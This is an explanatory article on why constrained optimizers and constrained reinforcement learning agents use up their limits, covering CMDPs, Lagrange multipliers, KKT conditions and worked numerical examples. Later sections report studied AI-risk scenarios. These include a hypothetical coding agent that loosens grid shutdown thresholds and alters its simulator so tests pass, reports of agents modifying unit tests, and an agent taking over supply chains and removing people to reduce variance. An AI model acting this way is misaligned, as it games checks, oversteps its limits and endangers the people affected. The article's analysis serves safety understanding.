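# Why constrained optimizers and constrained reinforcement learning agents settle on constraint boundaries

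## What it means to put a limit on an optimizing agent

Constrained optimization is the mathematics of getting as much as possible of one quantity while keeping others within limits. Engineers use it to run power stations and airlines. Researchers also use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, to train programs that should do a task well without causing too much harm. An agent is any program that chooses actions, and an optimizing agent chooses them to make some number large. An optimizing agent with a limit will usually go right up to it, because stopping short tends to reduce its reward.

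The question comes up whenever someone gives an agent standing permission to act. In a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in June, a minister pointed to Mastercard's Agent Pay, which has controls that consumers set, and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, which is meant to let approved AI agents find and buy things for users within spending limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical specification for purchases by software agents, has a mode for this called "Human Not Present". The user reads and approves a set of constraints once, and the agent then assembles each purchase and signs for it with its own key, without checking with the user again.

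Even spending, which is easy to limit, can be limited in several ways. AP2's *Payment Mandate* document provides an amount range, which caps each payment, and a budget, which caps the running total. Google Ads has a looser limit. Advertisers set an average daily budget, and Google's software spends more on days when it predicts more clicks or sales and less on other days. According to Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*, most campaigns can cost up to twice the average daily budget on any one day and at most 30.4 times that budget in a month. An advertiser who sets a $10 budget may therefore pay $20 in a day and $304 in a month, and fifteen $20 days would account for $300 of that.

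Limits on speed and harm differ in a similar way. The EU's rules for automated driving systems, published on EUR-Lex, require a vehicle to obey the applicable speed limits. Where no specific traffic rule exists, they also cap horizontal acceleration at 2.4 metres per second squared for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, except in emergencies. These limits apply at every moment. For harm, the manufacturer must define acceptance criteria for the residual risk, taking into account accident data and the record of careful, competent drivers. These criteria apply across many journeys, so one bad journey does not settle whether the vehicle meets them.

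### Objective, constraint and slack

The objective, or reward, is the quantity the agent tries to maximize. A constraint, or limit, is a condition that a solution must meet. Solutions that meet every constraint are feasible, and together they form the feasible set. Slack is the unused part of a limit. When a solution leaves no slack in a constraint, that constraint is active, and the solution lies on the boundary of the feasible set.

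In the sample data in AP2's payment document, the user approves payments from $0 to $200.00, and the agent later submits one of $199.00. The payment is feasible and leaves $1.00 of slack, so the constraint is inactive. Someone made up these figures to illustrate a file format, so they are not evidence about how real shopping agents behave. The agent's objective is presumably the quality of the purchase as the user judges it, rather than the amount spent, so whether the agent ends up near $200 depends on whether better goods cost more.

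With several constraints, a solution has to meet all of them. Suppose the same user also sets a total budget of $1,000, and the agent has already spent $880. A $150 payment is within the $200 limit, but it would bring the total to $1,030, so it isn't allowed.

### Policies, episodes and the constrained Markov decision process

An agent that acts repeatedly has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, rather than a single solution. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a policy as a function from states to probability distributions over actions, so a policy can tell the agent to brake with probability 0.9 and swerve with probability 0.1 in a given state. An episode is one complete run of the task. The same policy can produce very different episodes because both the agent's choices and the environment's responses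 may be random.

Cost measures undesired behaviour. The agent incurs some cost, possibly zero, at each step, and the cost of an episode is the sum over its steps. The budget, d, is the amount the person in charge allows.

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which papers usually trace to Altman (1999). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, a probability distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state based only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds a cost for each action in each state and a budget for that cost.

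For a policy π and an episode of H steps, with reward r and cost c at each step, write

J_R(π) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

J_C(π) = the expected value of c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H

where "expected" means the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The problem is then:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

For a reinforcement learning agent, the feasible set is a set of policies. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as all policies π with J_C(π) ≤ d. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same condition in words, calling a policy feasible if its expected total cost stays within the threshold. In this model, feasibility is a property of the policy, not of a single episode, so one episode with a cost of four times d does not by itself show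 that the agent broke its limit.

In the shopping case, AP2 uses deterministic code to check each purchase against the user's constraints before any money moves. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, and if the check works, the agent's intentions hardly matter. A CMDP has no such check. Its limit is a condition in the problem that the training software tries to solve, and nothing in the model stops an episode that is going badly.

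Many papers discount, multiplying the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a unit of cost at step 100 counts for only about 0.37, so a discounted budget of 25 can allow more than 25 incidents that each have a cost of 1. Notation also varies. Some papers write the budget as κ, ξ or β, and Jiang, Mai and colleagues use d for the cost and c_max for the budget in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. Here d is always the budget, and costs are undiscounted and never negative.

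### The multiplier as a price on cost

A CMDP keeps costs separate from the reward and gives each kind of cost its own budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the alternative, putting penalties in the reward, can encourage safe behaviour but rarely guarantees it, and that a single number cannot cleanly express several different constraints at once. A budget also lets the designer set the limit on collisions directly, whereas a penalty requires choosing an exchange rate in advance, say 50 points of reward per collision, and learning only after training how many collisions the agent makes at that rate.

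The exchange rate comes back in the solution, though, because the usual method of training under a budget converts it into a price. That price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. In the form that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the problem becomes

minimize over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, the expression is a score in which each unit of cost subtracts λ units. If a shortcut brings 3 more reward and 4 more cost, then at λ = 0.5 it raises the score by 3 − 2 = 1, and the agent takes it. At λ = 1 it lowers the score by 1, and the agent doesn't take it. The term λd is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy scores best at a given λ, but it does affect the choice of λ. If the average cost is above d, the bracket is positive and the minimization over λ raises λ. If the average cost is below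 d, the minimization lowers λ towards zero.

Part of the appeal of a weighted penalty is convenience. Wachi and colleagues note that the expected value of a weighted sum of reward and cost is the weighted sum of their expected values (provided that both use the same discount), so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can treat "reward minus λ times cost" as a plain reward. But a penalty is less precise than a limit. Jiang and colleagues stress that the multiplier penalizes every episode for its cost, even those well within the budget.

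### The example: four ways of working

A small example with invented numbers can show most of what limits do to an optimizing agent. In each episode, the agent chooses one of four ways of working. The reward could be the value of the work, and the cost could be the number of complaints about it.

| Way of working | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 |
| Brisk | 14 | 20 |
| Reckless | 40 | 100 |
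| Extreme | 60 | 400 |

The budget is d = 25. Without a limit, the agent always picks extreme, because its reward of 60 is the largest available and its cost of 400 is not part of the objective.

There is only one state and one step, so a policy is just four probabilities that add up to 1: the chances of picking careful, brisk, reckless and extreme. Call them p₁ to p₄. Then

J_R = 10p₁ + 14p₂ + 40p₃ + 60p₄

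J_C = 20p₂ + 100p₃ + 400p₄

A policy that chooses careful or brisk with equal probability has an expected reward of 12 and an expected cost of 10. Under a limit of 25 on expected cost, it is feasible with a slack of 15. A policy that always chooses reckless has an expected cost of 100, which exceeds the limit by 75.

### Four forms of the same limit

Cost varies from episode to episode, so a limit of "at most 25" is incomplete until we specify which measure of cost it applies to. Jiang and colleagues list the four most important versions of this limit in their introduction. Let C be the cost of an episode.

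- An expected-cost constraint keeps the average of C over all episodes at or below d, which is the CMDP's own condition, J_C ≤ d.
- A chance constraint, or Value-at-Risk (VaR) constraint in finance, keeps the probability that C exceeds d at or below some small number δ.
- A constraint on Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) keeps the average of C over the worst share α of episodes at or below d, and with α = 0.1 that means the worst tenth.
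- A per-episode limit allows no episode at all in which C exceeds d.

With the same four options and the same number, 25, the agent in the example behaves differently under each of the four limits. The first form of limit is the most common in research, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes the CVaR version as a replacement that accounts for rare episodes with very high cost.

The names in this list are not used consistently. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, a chance constraint limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during an episode, whereas Jiang and colleagues limit the probability that total cost exceeds the budget. Jiang and colleagues also write their CVaR constraint as a cap on the average excess over the budget across all episodes, which is related to, but different from, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. The term "CVaR-constrained"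 in a product description is therefore ambiguous without the formula.

The survey also covers limits that apply at every step, such as a speed limit. These need no separate treatment here because they can be written as per-episode limits. For example, if the cost is 1 for each second above the speed limit and 0 otherwise, and the per-episode limit is d = 0, an episode stays within the limit only if the vehicle never speeds.

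The choice of what counts as an episode can also change the form of a limit, even when the numbers stay the same. If an episode is a day, the Google advertiser's $10 limits average spending per episode, and a hard cap of $20 applies to each episode. If an episode is a month, the $304 is a per-episode limit that no campaign under the standard rule may exceed. The same $10 setting gives firm protection to an advertiser who cares about the monthly bill, but much less to one who needs each day's spending to stay near $10.

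## Predicting whether a limit will be used up

Someone who sets a budget of 25 can often predict before training how much of it the agent will use, by asking where the best solution would lie without the limit. The reasoning is easiest to follow with one variable, and it carries over to agents almost unchanged.

### One variable

Suppose an optimizer chooses x to maximize −(x − 3)², subject to x ≤ a. The objective peaks at x = 3. Lee (2026) sets a version of this problem as an exercise for robotics students in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*.

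When a = 2, the point x = 1.5 leaves 0.5 of slack, and the objective there is −2.25 and still rising. Moving to x = 1.6 raises it to −1.96 without breaking the limit, so 1.5 can't be the best choice. The same argument rules out every other point below 2. At x = 2, any step that would raise the objective would break the limit, so the optimizer stops there with no slack. When a = 5, the objective stops rising at x = 3, so the optimizer stays there and leaves 2 units unused.

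A point that leaves slack in a limit can be the best one only if the objective has stopped rising there. Bariya (2026), in *Duality in Optimization*, illustrates solutions both inside a limit and on its boundary, and adds that in complex real-world problems the solution typically lies on a boundary. Bariya gives no statistics for this, but there is reason to expect it, because people seldom set limits on things that would have stayed small anyway.

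An objective with two peaks can leave part of a limit unused even when the best point overall lies outside the limit. Suppose the objective has a peak of height 5 at x = 1, falls to 0 at x = 4, and then climbs to 100 at x = 10. Under the limit x ≤ 4, the best feasible point is x = 1, which leaves 3 units of slack. Moving from there toward the limit only lowers the objective, which doesn't rise again until x passes 4.

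### Linear programs

In a linear program, the objective is a weighted sum of the variables, and each limit bounds such a sum. Suppose an agent divides at most 2 hours between two tasks, spending x₁ hours on the first, worth 2 per hour, and x₂ hours on the second, worth 1 per hour. The objective is 2x₁ + x₂, and the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

From any point inside the triangle, more time on either task helps, so the agent moves out to the slanted edge, where it has used both hours. Along that edge, each hour it shifts from the second task to the first gains 2 and loses 1. These amounts stay the same along the whole edge, so the agent keeps shifting time until it reaches the corner (2, 0), where the second task gets no time even though it is worth something.

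The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. If the feasible set is bounded and not empty, at least one corner, or vertex, is among the best solutions. (If an hour were worth the same on both tasks, the whole slanted edge would be equally good, corners included.)

A curved objective can have its best feasible point partway along an edge. On the same triangle, Lee considers an objective that gets smaller as the squared distance from the ideal point (2, 1) grows. The best feasible point is (1.5, 0.5), on the slanted edge, so the two hours are still used up, but both tasks get some time.

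### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions, put these observations into a form that covers curved objectives, many variables and many limits. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them in 1951, and scholars later found that William Karush had stated them in a master's thesis in 1939. For the problem of maximizing f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ d, they require that a number λ exists, the Lagrange multiplier, for which all of the following hold at the best point:

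- g(x) ≤ d (feasibility)
- λ ≥ 0 (the sign condition)
- slope of f = λ × slope of g, in every direction (stationarity)
- λ × (d − g(x)) = 0 (complementary slackness)

Feasibility only restates the limit. Stationarity means that no small change can raise f without also raising g, since the optimizer would make any such change. At the point (1.5, 0.5) in Lee's problem, extra time on either task raises the objective at a rate of 1 per hour. If the rates differed, moving a few minutes from one task to the other would raise the objective. Each extra hour also uses one hour of the limit, so λ = 1.

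The sign condition requires λ to be nonnegative at an optimum. If λ were negative, the objective would rise as the cost fell, so the optimizer could improve by moving away from the limit and would not settle there.

Complementary slackness predicts whether a limit gets used up. The product of each limit's multiplier and its slack is zero, so at least one of them must be zero. A positive multiplier therefore means the limit is used up, while a limit with slack has a multiplier of zero, because an optimizer with budget to spare gains nothing from a little more. In Lee's problem, the rules x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 have slack of 1.5 and 0.5, so both have a multiplier of zero.

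*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the multipliers at the best point let us identify which limits are active. A positive multiplier proves that a limit is active, but a multiplier of zero doesn't prove that it has slack. In the one-variable problem with a = 3, the limit is exactly at the objective's maximum, so the optimizer stops on the boundary with λ = 0, and it would stop at the same point without the limit.

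Multipliers read off a solved problem can mislead in two other ways. First, two rules may impose the same restriction in different words. Lee gives a case where this happens, and infinitely many pairs of multipliers satisfy the conditions. A low multiplier on one rule may then just mean that the other rule has a high one. Second, the conditions only concern small steps, so on a circle both the best and the worst point for a linear objective satisfy them. They guarantee a global optimum when the problem is convex, which for a maximization means, roughly, that the objective is a single hill and the feasible set has no dents or gaps.

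### The theorem for agents

A reinforcement learning agent's optimization problem becomes convex when we describe its policy by what it does on average over an episode. The problem doesn't look convex when we describe the policy by its action probabilities. Expected reward is a complicated function of those probabilities, since an early choice affects which states the agent reaches later.

The occupancy measure of a policy π is a table with one entry for each state s and action a:

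ρ_π(s, a) = the expected number of times per episode that the agent is in state s and takes action a.

J_R(π) is the sum of the occupancy measure's entries, each weighted by its reward r(s, a), and J_C(π) is the same sum weighted by cost. Both are linear in the entries, as in a linear program. In the example with four ways of working, the occupancy measure is the four probabilities p₁ to p₄.

Occupancy measures can also be averaged, and the average of two of them is again the occupancy measure of some policy. The reason is that a table belongs to a policy exactly when its entries are non-negative and the visits to each state balance: expected visits equal the chance of starting there plus expected arrivals from elsewhere. These are linear equations, and if two tables satisfy them, so does any weighted average of the two. (When episodes have a fixed length, the state must include the step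 number.)

Dividing each entry by the total for its state recovers the policy. Suppose policy A reaches a junction in 90% of episodes and always turns left, while policy B reaches it in 10% and always turns right. Averaging their entries equally gives 0.45 left turns and 0.05 right turns per episode, so the matching policy turns left at the junction with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Averaging the two policies' choices at the junction would wrongly give 0.5.

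Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this to prove that the agent spends its whole budget under fairly mild conditions. They assume finitely many states and actions, at least one feasible policy, and that every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit. Then every constrained optimum, meaning every best policy among the feasible ones, has an expected cost of exactly d. They use a discounted occupancy measure, but the argument is the same without discounting:

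1. Suppose the claim is false. Then some constrained optimum has reward R₁ and cost C₁, with C₁ < d.
2. Take a policy that is best when there is no limit, with reward R₂ and cost C₂. By assumption, C₂ > d.
3. R₂ must be greater than R₁. It can't be lower, because R₂ is the highest reward available. If it were equal, the supposed optimum would be a feasible policy with the highest possible reward, and the assumption says there is none.
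4. Average the two occupancy measures, giving weight w to the unconstrained best and 1 − w to the supposed optimum. Some policy has this average as its occupancy measure. Its reward is R₁ + w(R₂ − R₁), which is more than R₁ for any positive w.
5. Its cost is C₁ + w(C₂ − C₁). This is at most d as long as w ≤ (d − C₁)/(C₂ − C₁). Both the top and the bottom of that fraction are positive, so there is room for a positive w.
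6. The new policy is feasible and earns more than the supposed optimum, which is a contradiction. So C₁ = d.

Always choosing brisk earns a reward of 14 at a cost of 20, which is 5 below the limit of 25. Without the limit, the best policy is always choosing extreme, which earns 60 at a cost of 400. If the agent mixes these two policies, the largest weight the limit allows on extreme is (25 − 20)/(400 − 20), or 1/76. An agent that chooses extreme in one episode out of 76 and brisk in the other 75 has an expected cost of exactly 25 and an expected reward of about 14.6. This isn't the best it can do, but it is better than always choosing brisk, because the agent uses the slack for a rare, very costly episode with a higher reward.

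Step 4 also removes the problem of the two hills, because a mixture lets the agent spend some episodes on each hill and skip the valley. The theorem depends on mixing, and most of its exceptions are situations in which mixing is impossible or doesn't help.

### What one more unit of budget buys

When the limit is active, the multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises with the budget. Economists call it a shadow price. Solving the linear program of the example for several budgets gives these values:

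| Budget d | Best expected reward | Gain from one more unit of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| 99 | 39.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.067 |
| 250 | 50 | 0.067 |
| 400 | 60 | 0 |
| 500 | 60 | 0 |

At d = 25 the multiplier is 0.3, so raising the budget to 26 would raise the best expected reward from 17.5 to 17.8. Above 100 the agent has to use the extreme option, which adds much less reward per unit of budget, and the multiplier falls to 20/300, or about 0.067. Above 400, more budget adds no reward. At exactly 100 there is no single multiplier, because the last unit of budget added 0.3 to the reward and the next would add only about 0.067.

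Lee warns that the multiplier is reliable only for small changes to the limit, even when the multiplier itself changes smoothly. In one of Lee's examples, the task is to minimize (x − 2)² with x ≤ 1, and the multiplier is 2. Loosening the limit by 0.01 should then lower the objective by about 0.02, and the actual decrease is 0.0199. Loosening it by 1 should lower the objective by 2, but the actual decrease is 1, because x has by then reached its ideal value.

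The multiplier is useful to whoever sets the limit because it measures how much the agent stands to gain from getting round it. If the system that counts complaints misses one per episode on average, the agent has in effect a budget of 26, and the best it can do improves by 0.3. A limit with a high multiplier therefore needs better measurement than one with a low multiplier. (The number depends on the units of reward, so only multipliers for the same objective are comparable.)

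A multiplier can replace the limit, as it does in training, but only if it has the right value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of minimizing x² subject to x ≥ 1. Replacing the limit with the term λ(1 − x), which penalizes x below 1 and rewards it above 1, puts the minimum at x = λ/2. With λ = 1, x is 0.5, which breaks the limit, and with λ = 3, x is 1.5, which is higher than necessary. With λ = 2, the multiplier of the original problem, x is exactly 1.

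A trained agent that isn't at the optimum has its own local exchange rate between cost and reward. Fan and colleagues compute it from two gradients, which are the directions in which small changes to the policy raise reward and cost fastest. If the two point partly the same way, a policy with slack can use some of it to gain reward. At a local rate of 0.3, using half of a slack of 5 gains about 0.75. If they don't, allowing more cost doesn't raise reward locally. For example, an agent whose remaining accidents come from clumsiness wouldn't get more reward by having more of them.

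### When a limit leaves slack

These questions cover the main cases in which the best policy stops short of the limit.

- Is the best unconstrained policy already feasible? In the example this happens once the budget reaches 400. One tie is enough: with a fifth way of working that had a reward of 60 and a cost of 10, the agent could always choose it, earn as much as with no limit, and leave 15 of its 25 unused.
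- Does another limit bind first? The shopper with only $120 left in total can't use up a $200 cap on the next payment. If the law forbade reckless and extreme work in the example, always brisk would be the best policy, with a cost of 20. The proof fails here because the policy it mixes in would break the other limit.
- Are the options discrete, with a gap between them? An agent that has to pick one way of working and keep to it can't mix. Under a limit of 25 it would choose brisk and leave 5 unused. Raising the budget to 99 would change nothing, and at 100 it would jump to reckless. A shopper making a single purchase is in the same position.
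- Does the agent pay a penalty for straying from a reference policy? Such a penalty can put the top of the hill inside the limit. Developers often train language models this way, keeping them close to the model they started from.
- Can the policy class reach the optimum? A policy class is the set of policies that a given program can represent. Fan and colleagues show that the theorem carries over when the class contains a policy as good as the true constrained optimum. Otherwise the two hills may come back. An agent with a single dial to turn might find that reward falls before it rises again, and that the second rise begins beyond the limit.

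The slack that the penalty leaves can vanish quickly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that maximizes β times its expected reward, minus its distance from a reference policy. They measure distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They call β "optimization pressure" and write it as λ. The best policy multiplies each option's reference probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

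Suppose the reference policy in the example chooses careful, brisk, reckless and extreme with probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. Its expected cost is 3.1. At β = 0.05 the agent's expected cost is about 10, well under the limit, so the limit has no effect. Doubling the pressure to β = 0.1, with the same reward and limit, would raise the expected cost to about 59 if the limit were not enforced, so the limit binds.

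Slack in a trained agent is therefore weak evidence of caution, and anyone judging the agent should find out which of these causes produced it. Slack caused by a gap between options disappears when the agent gains a new option or the ability to randomize. Slack may also come from the training method, because the theorem describes the best policy and training may stop at a different one. Fan and colleagues, whose own method steers the policy towards the boundary, report that two other methods settled well inside the limit on a simulated navigation task.

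### Quantities that no limit mentions

Without a budget, the agent in the example incurs the highest cost in the table, although its objective does not reward cost. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote more generally in a 2014 online discussion that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often set the others to extreme values, and the solution may be very bad if people care about one of those.

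*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. Every attribute uses up a shared resource and has a floor below which it can't go. The paper proves that if the agent's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resource on an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

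One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can sum to at most 100. Suppose none can go below zero. The total is highest, at 20, when each value is 5. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement quality, the optimizer raises both to about 7.1 and reduces diversity and well-being to zero. The optimizer's score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total the designer cares about falls from 20 to 14.1.

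The size of the loss depends on the floors, the lowest values the neglected attributes can take. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that there may be no loss, for example when the neglected attributes matter little. They also give the exact condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, the floor under some unmentioned attribute must be low enough, and no amount of the other attributes, within the resource limit, can make up for one that falls without end. Putting a limit on a neglected attribute raises its floor. The attribute will probably still end up there, so the limit should be a value the designer could accept permanently.

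Russell's word "often" matters, because nothing makes a quantity drift if it doesn't compete with the objective for anything. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), argues that even an agent told to reach an ordinary value, such as 15 widgets, can be driven to extremes. Suppose its objective is −(v − 15)², where v, the number of widgets, is partly random. The expected score is then minus the variance of v, minus the squared gap between its average and 15. A factory that averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2 scores −4, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.25. Once the average is right, the agent can raise its expected score only by reducing the variance. In the post's scenario, it does so by building excess capacity, taking over its supply chain and removing people who might interfere. The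 algebra is correct, but whether an agent goes that far depends on whether it has such options and can find them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the name "edge instantiation" for the hypothesis that this is a stubborn problem. Under this hypothesis, the highest-scoring solution for most objectives people might write down lies at an edge of the possibilities and looks bizarre to the person who wrote the objective. His best-known example is about a proposal to build AI that makes people smile by training it on pictures of smiling faces. He replied that covering everything in molecule-sized smiling faces would produce the highest count.

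Forbidding a bizarre solution moves the optimum elsewhere. In the example without a budget, the agent chooses reckless if extreme is forbidden, and brisk if reckless is forbidden too. A prohibition is another constraint, so the agent either goes as close to the forbidden region as it can or moves to the next-best local optimum. In one of Yudkowsky's cases, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the building because more water scores higher. When a rule forbids it from moving more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the water. Even if the goal is rewritten as "full or not full", the agent can still build backups to raise the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

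Many people object that present systems, such as language models, do not score every possible plan and pick the best one. Training shapes a language model's behaviour, starting from imitation of human text. Marklund and colleagues accept part of this objection, acknowledging that most examples of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the objective) in earlier research were harmless and that designers can usually patch an objective once they have seen it fail.

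Marklund and colleagues reply that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and that the danger grows with competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its owner scores it on the number of outages, most of which are protective shutdowns, and on simulation tests. A weak agent would do little harm because it would struggle to get any change accepted. A strong one could loosen the thresholds that trigger the shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, leaving the grid open to a catastrophic blackout. Current systems have already done something similar on a small scale. Marklund and colleagues cite reports of agents that modified unit tests (small automatic checks of code) to improve their benchmark results.

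There is also a proof that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to disaster unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. The main version assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is a harsh assumption because people can generalize from one bad outcome to similar ones. A relaxed version groups similar outcomes together, and the accompanying argument is that the amount of information needed would probably still be prohibitive. The result is a serious warning about very strong optimizers, but it doesn't show how capable an agent must be before the trouble starts.

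The objection correctly describes many present systems, which operate some way inside their limits for the reasons in the checklist. It is much less reliable as a forecast. Marklund and colleagues recommend keeping the policy close to a base policy and stopping training early. Both protections leave slack by restricting how hard the agent optimizes, but they also restrict how useful it can be, so developers have a continuing reason to relax them.

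## How an agent spends a limit on average cost

When the average cost may be at most 25, the best policy in the example is to work recklessly in a quarter of episodes and carefully in the rest. The expected reward is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5, and the expected cost is 0.25 × 100 = 25, exactly the limit. Each careful episode has a cost of 0, while each reckless one has a cost of 100, four times the limit.

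The agent never works briskly, even though brisk work stays within the limit in every episode and earns more than careful work. If it worked briskly in 100 episodes, it would earn a total reward of 1,400 at a total cost of 2,000. Working carefully in 80 of them and recklessly in the other 20 would also cost 2,000, but it would earn 1,600. That is 2 more per episode at the same average cost, so no policy that includes brisk work can be the best one.

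Compared with careful work, extreme work earns 50 more for 400 more cost, or 0.125 per extra unit of cost. Brisk work earns 0.2 per extra unit and reckless work earns 0.3. An agent with a scarce budget does best by using it where each unit adds the most, so extreme work is a poor use of it.

No policy within the cost limit can have an average reward above 17.5. For each way of working, the reward is at most 10 + 0.3 × cost, which is 10 for careful, 16 for brisk, 40 for reckless and 130 for extreme. The same bound holds for any average of the four, so J_R ≤ 10 + 0.3 × J_C, which is at most 17.5 when J_C is at most 25. The 0.3 is the multiplier at this budget. Only careful and reckless reach their bounds, so any policy within the limit that gives weight to brisk or extreme averages less than 17.5.

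### How many policies an optimum mixes

The best policy here mixes two deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The agent picks one of the two at random before the episode and follows it to the end. Two are enough because there is only one limit on average cost. With K such limits, some optimal policy mixes at most K + 1 deterministic policies.

The explanation uses the set of occupancy measures, the tables of expected visits from the previous section. This set is a solid with flat faces and corners. A corner is a point that is not an average of two other points in the set. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove that the corners are exactly the tables of deterministic policies. When the state includes the step number, both directions have a simple argument:

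- Suppose a policy turns left at some junction with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.7. The agent could toss that coin before the episode starts and have the same expected visits. The policy's table is therefore 0.3 times the table for "always left" plus 0.7 times the table for "always right", so it isn't a corner.
- A deterministic policy's table has a zero for every action the policy doesn't take. Two non-negative numbers average to zero only if both are zero, so any two tables that average to this one have zeros in the same places. Both then describe the same behaviour, so they are the same table.

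Without limits, some corner is always among the best points, so the agent needs no randomness. A limit on average cost makes a flat cut through the solid, creating new corners where the cut crosses an edge. Every point on an edge is a mixture of the two corners at its ends. With K active limits, the best point may lie inside a face of the original solid with up to K dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in such a face is a weighted average of at most K + 1 of the face's corners.

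In the example the solid is a tetrahedron with one corner for each way of working. The limit of 25 keeps two of those corners and cuts four edges, so the best policy has to be one of six:

| Policy | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0 | 10 |
| Always brisk | 20 | 14 |
| Careful, but reckless in 1 episode out of 4 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Careful, but extreme in 1 episode out of 16 | 25 | 13.1 |
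| Brisk, but reckless in 1 episode out of 16 | 25 | 15.6 |
| Brisk, but extreme in 1 episode out of 76 | 25 | 14.6 |

*Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) uses the corners to make learning faster. Randomized policies form a continuum, so there are always worse policies arbitrarily close to the best one. But the best corner is better than the next best by a definite gap, about 1.9 here, which a learning algorithm can look for.

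Suppose a regulator adds a second limit, that the agent may work recklessly in at most 20% of episodes. This is also a limit on an average, with a cost of 1 for each reckless episode and a budget of 0.2. Reckless work at that rate uses 20 of the 25 units of the complaint budget. The best use of the remaining 5 is brisk work in a quarter of episodes, with careful work in the other 55%. The reward falls to 17. Under two limits, the agent now mixes three ways of working, including brisk work, which was useless before.

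Long before constrained reinforcement learning, Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied systems that run indefinitely under one limit on long-run average cost. They proved that the best policy is either a single deterministic policy or a mix of two, with a biased coin choosing between them at each step. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extended this to K limits and showed that the agent never needs to randomize in more than K states. Under one limit, then, an optimal agent can act deterministically in every state but one. Altman's 1999 book brought the theory together, and Piunovskiy and Zhang extended it to undiscounted total costs in settings where some policies never finish the task.

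These theorems concern the best policy. For an arbitrary policy, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, show that a mix of d + 1 deterministic policies is enough to match its performance on d measures, including the objective. With one reward and one cost, that means up to three. In the example, plotting reward against cost gives a triangle of achievable points, with careful, reckless and extreme at the corners and brisk inside. Matching a typical policy, which also lies inside the triangle, takes all three corners, but the best policy under a limit lies on an edge, so two are enough.

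Sun and Pappas (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, tightened the K + 1 bound. They study a scheduler that lets at most one of several sensors transmit in each time slot. Each sensor has a limit on how often it transmits, and there is also a limit on the total. With two sensors there are three limits, so the classical bound is four policies. But the total is the sum of the two sensors' transmissions, so only two of the limits are independent, and three policies are enough. In general, the number needed is at most one more than the number of independent limits that bind at the optimum. An agent with ten limits, only one of which binds, needs to mix at most two policies.

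In their numerical case, the best deterministic scheduler's transmission rate drops in steps as the penalty per transmission rises, and the total budget of 0.5 transmissions per slot falls between two of the resulting rates. Using the whole budget in the best way therefore requires randomizing between schedulers.

### Where the randomness comes from

Many organizations would be uncomfortable with an agent that chooses between actions at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, predicts questions about accountability and explanation if a die decides what each visitor to a website sees. However, the best deterministic policy can be much worse than the best randomized one, and even deciding whether a deterministic policy can meet the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. If randomized policies are allowed, the problem is an ordinary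 linear program.

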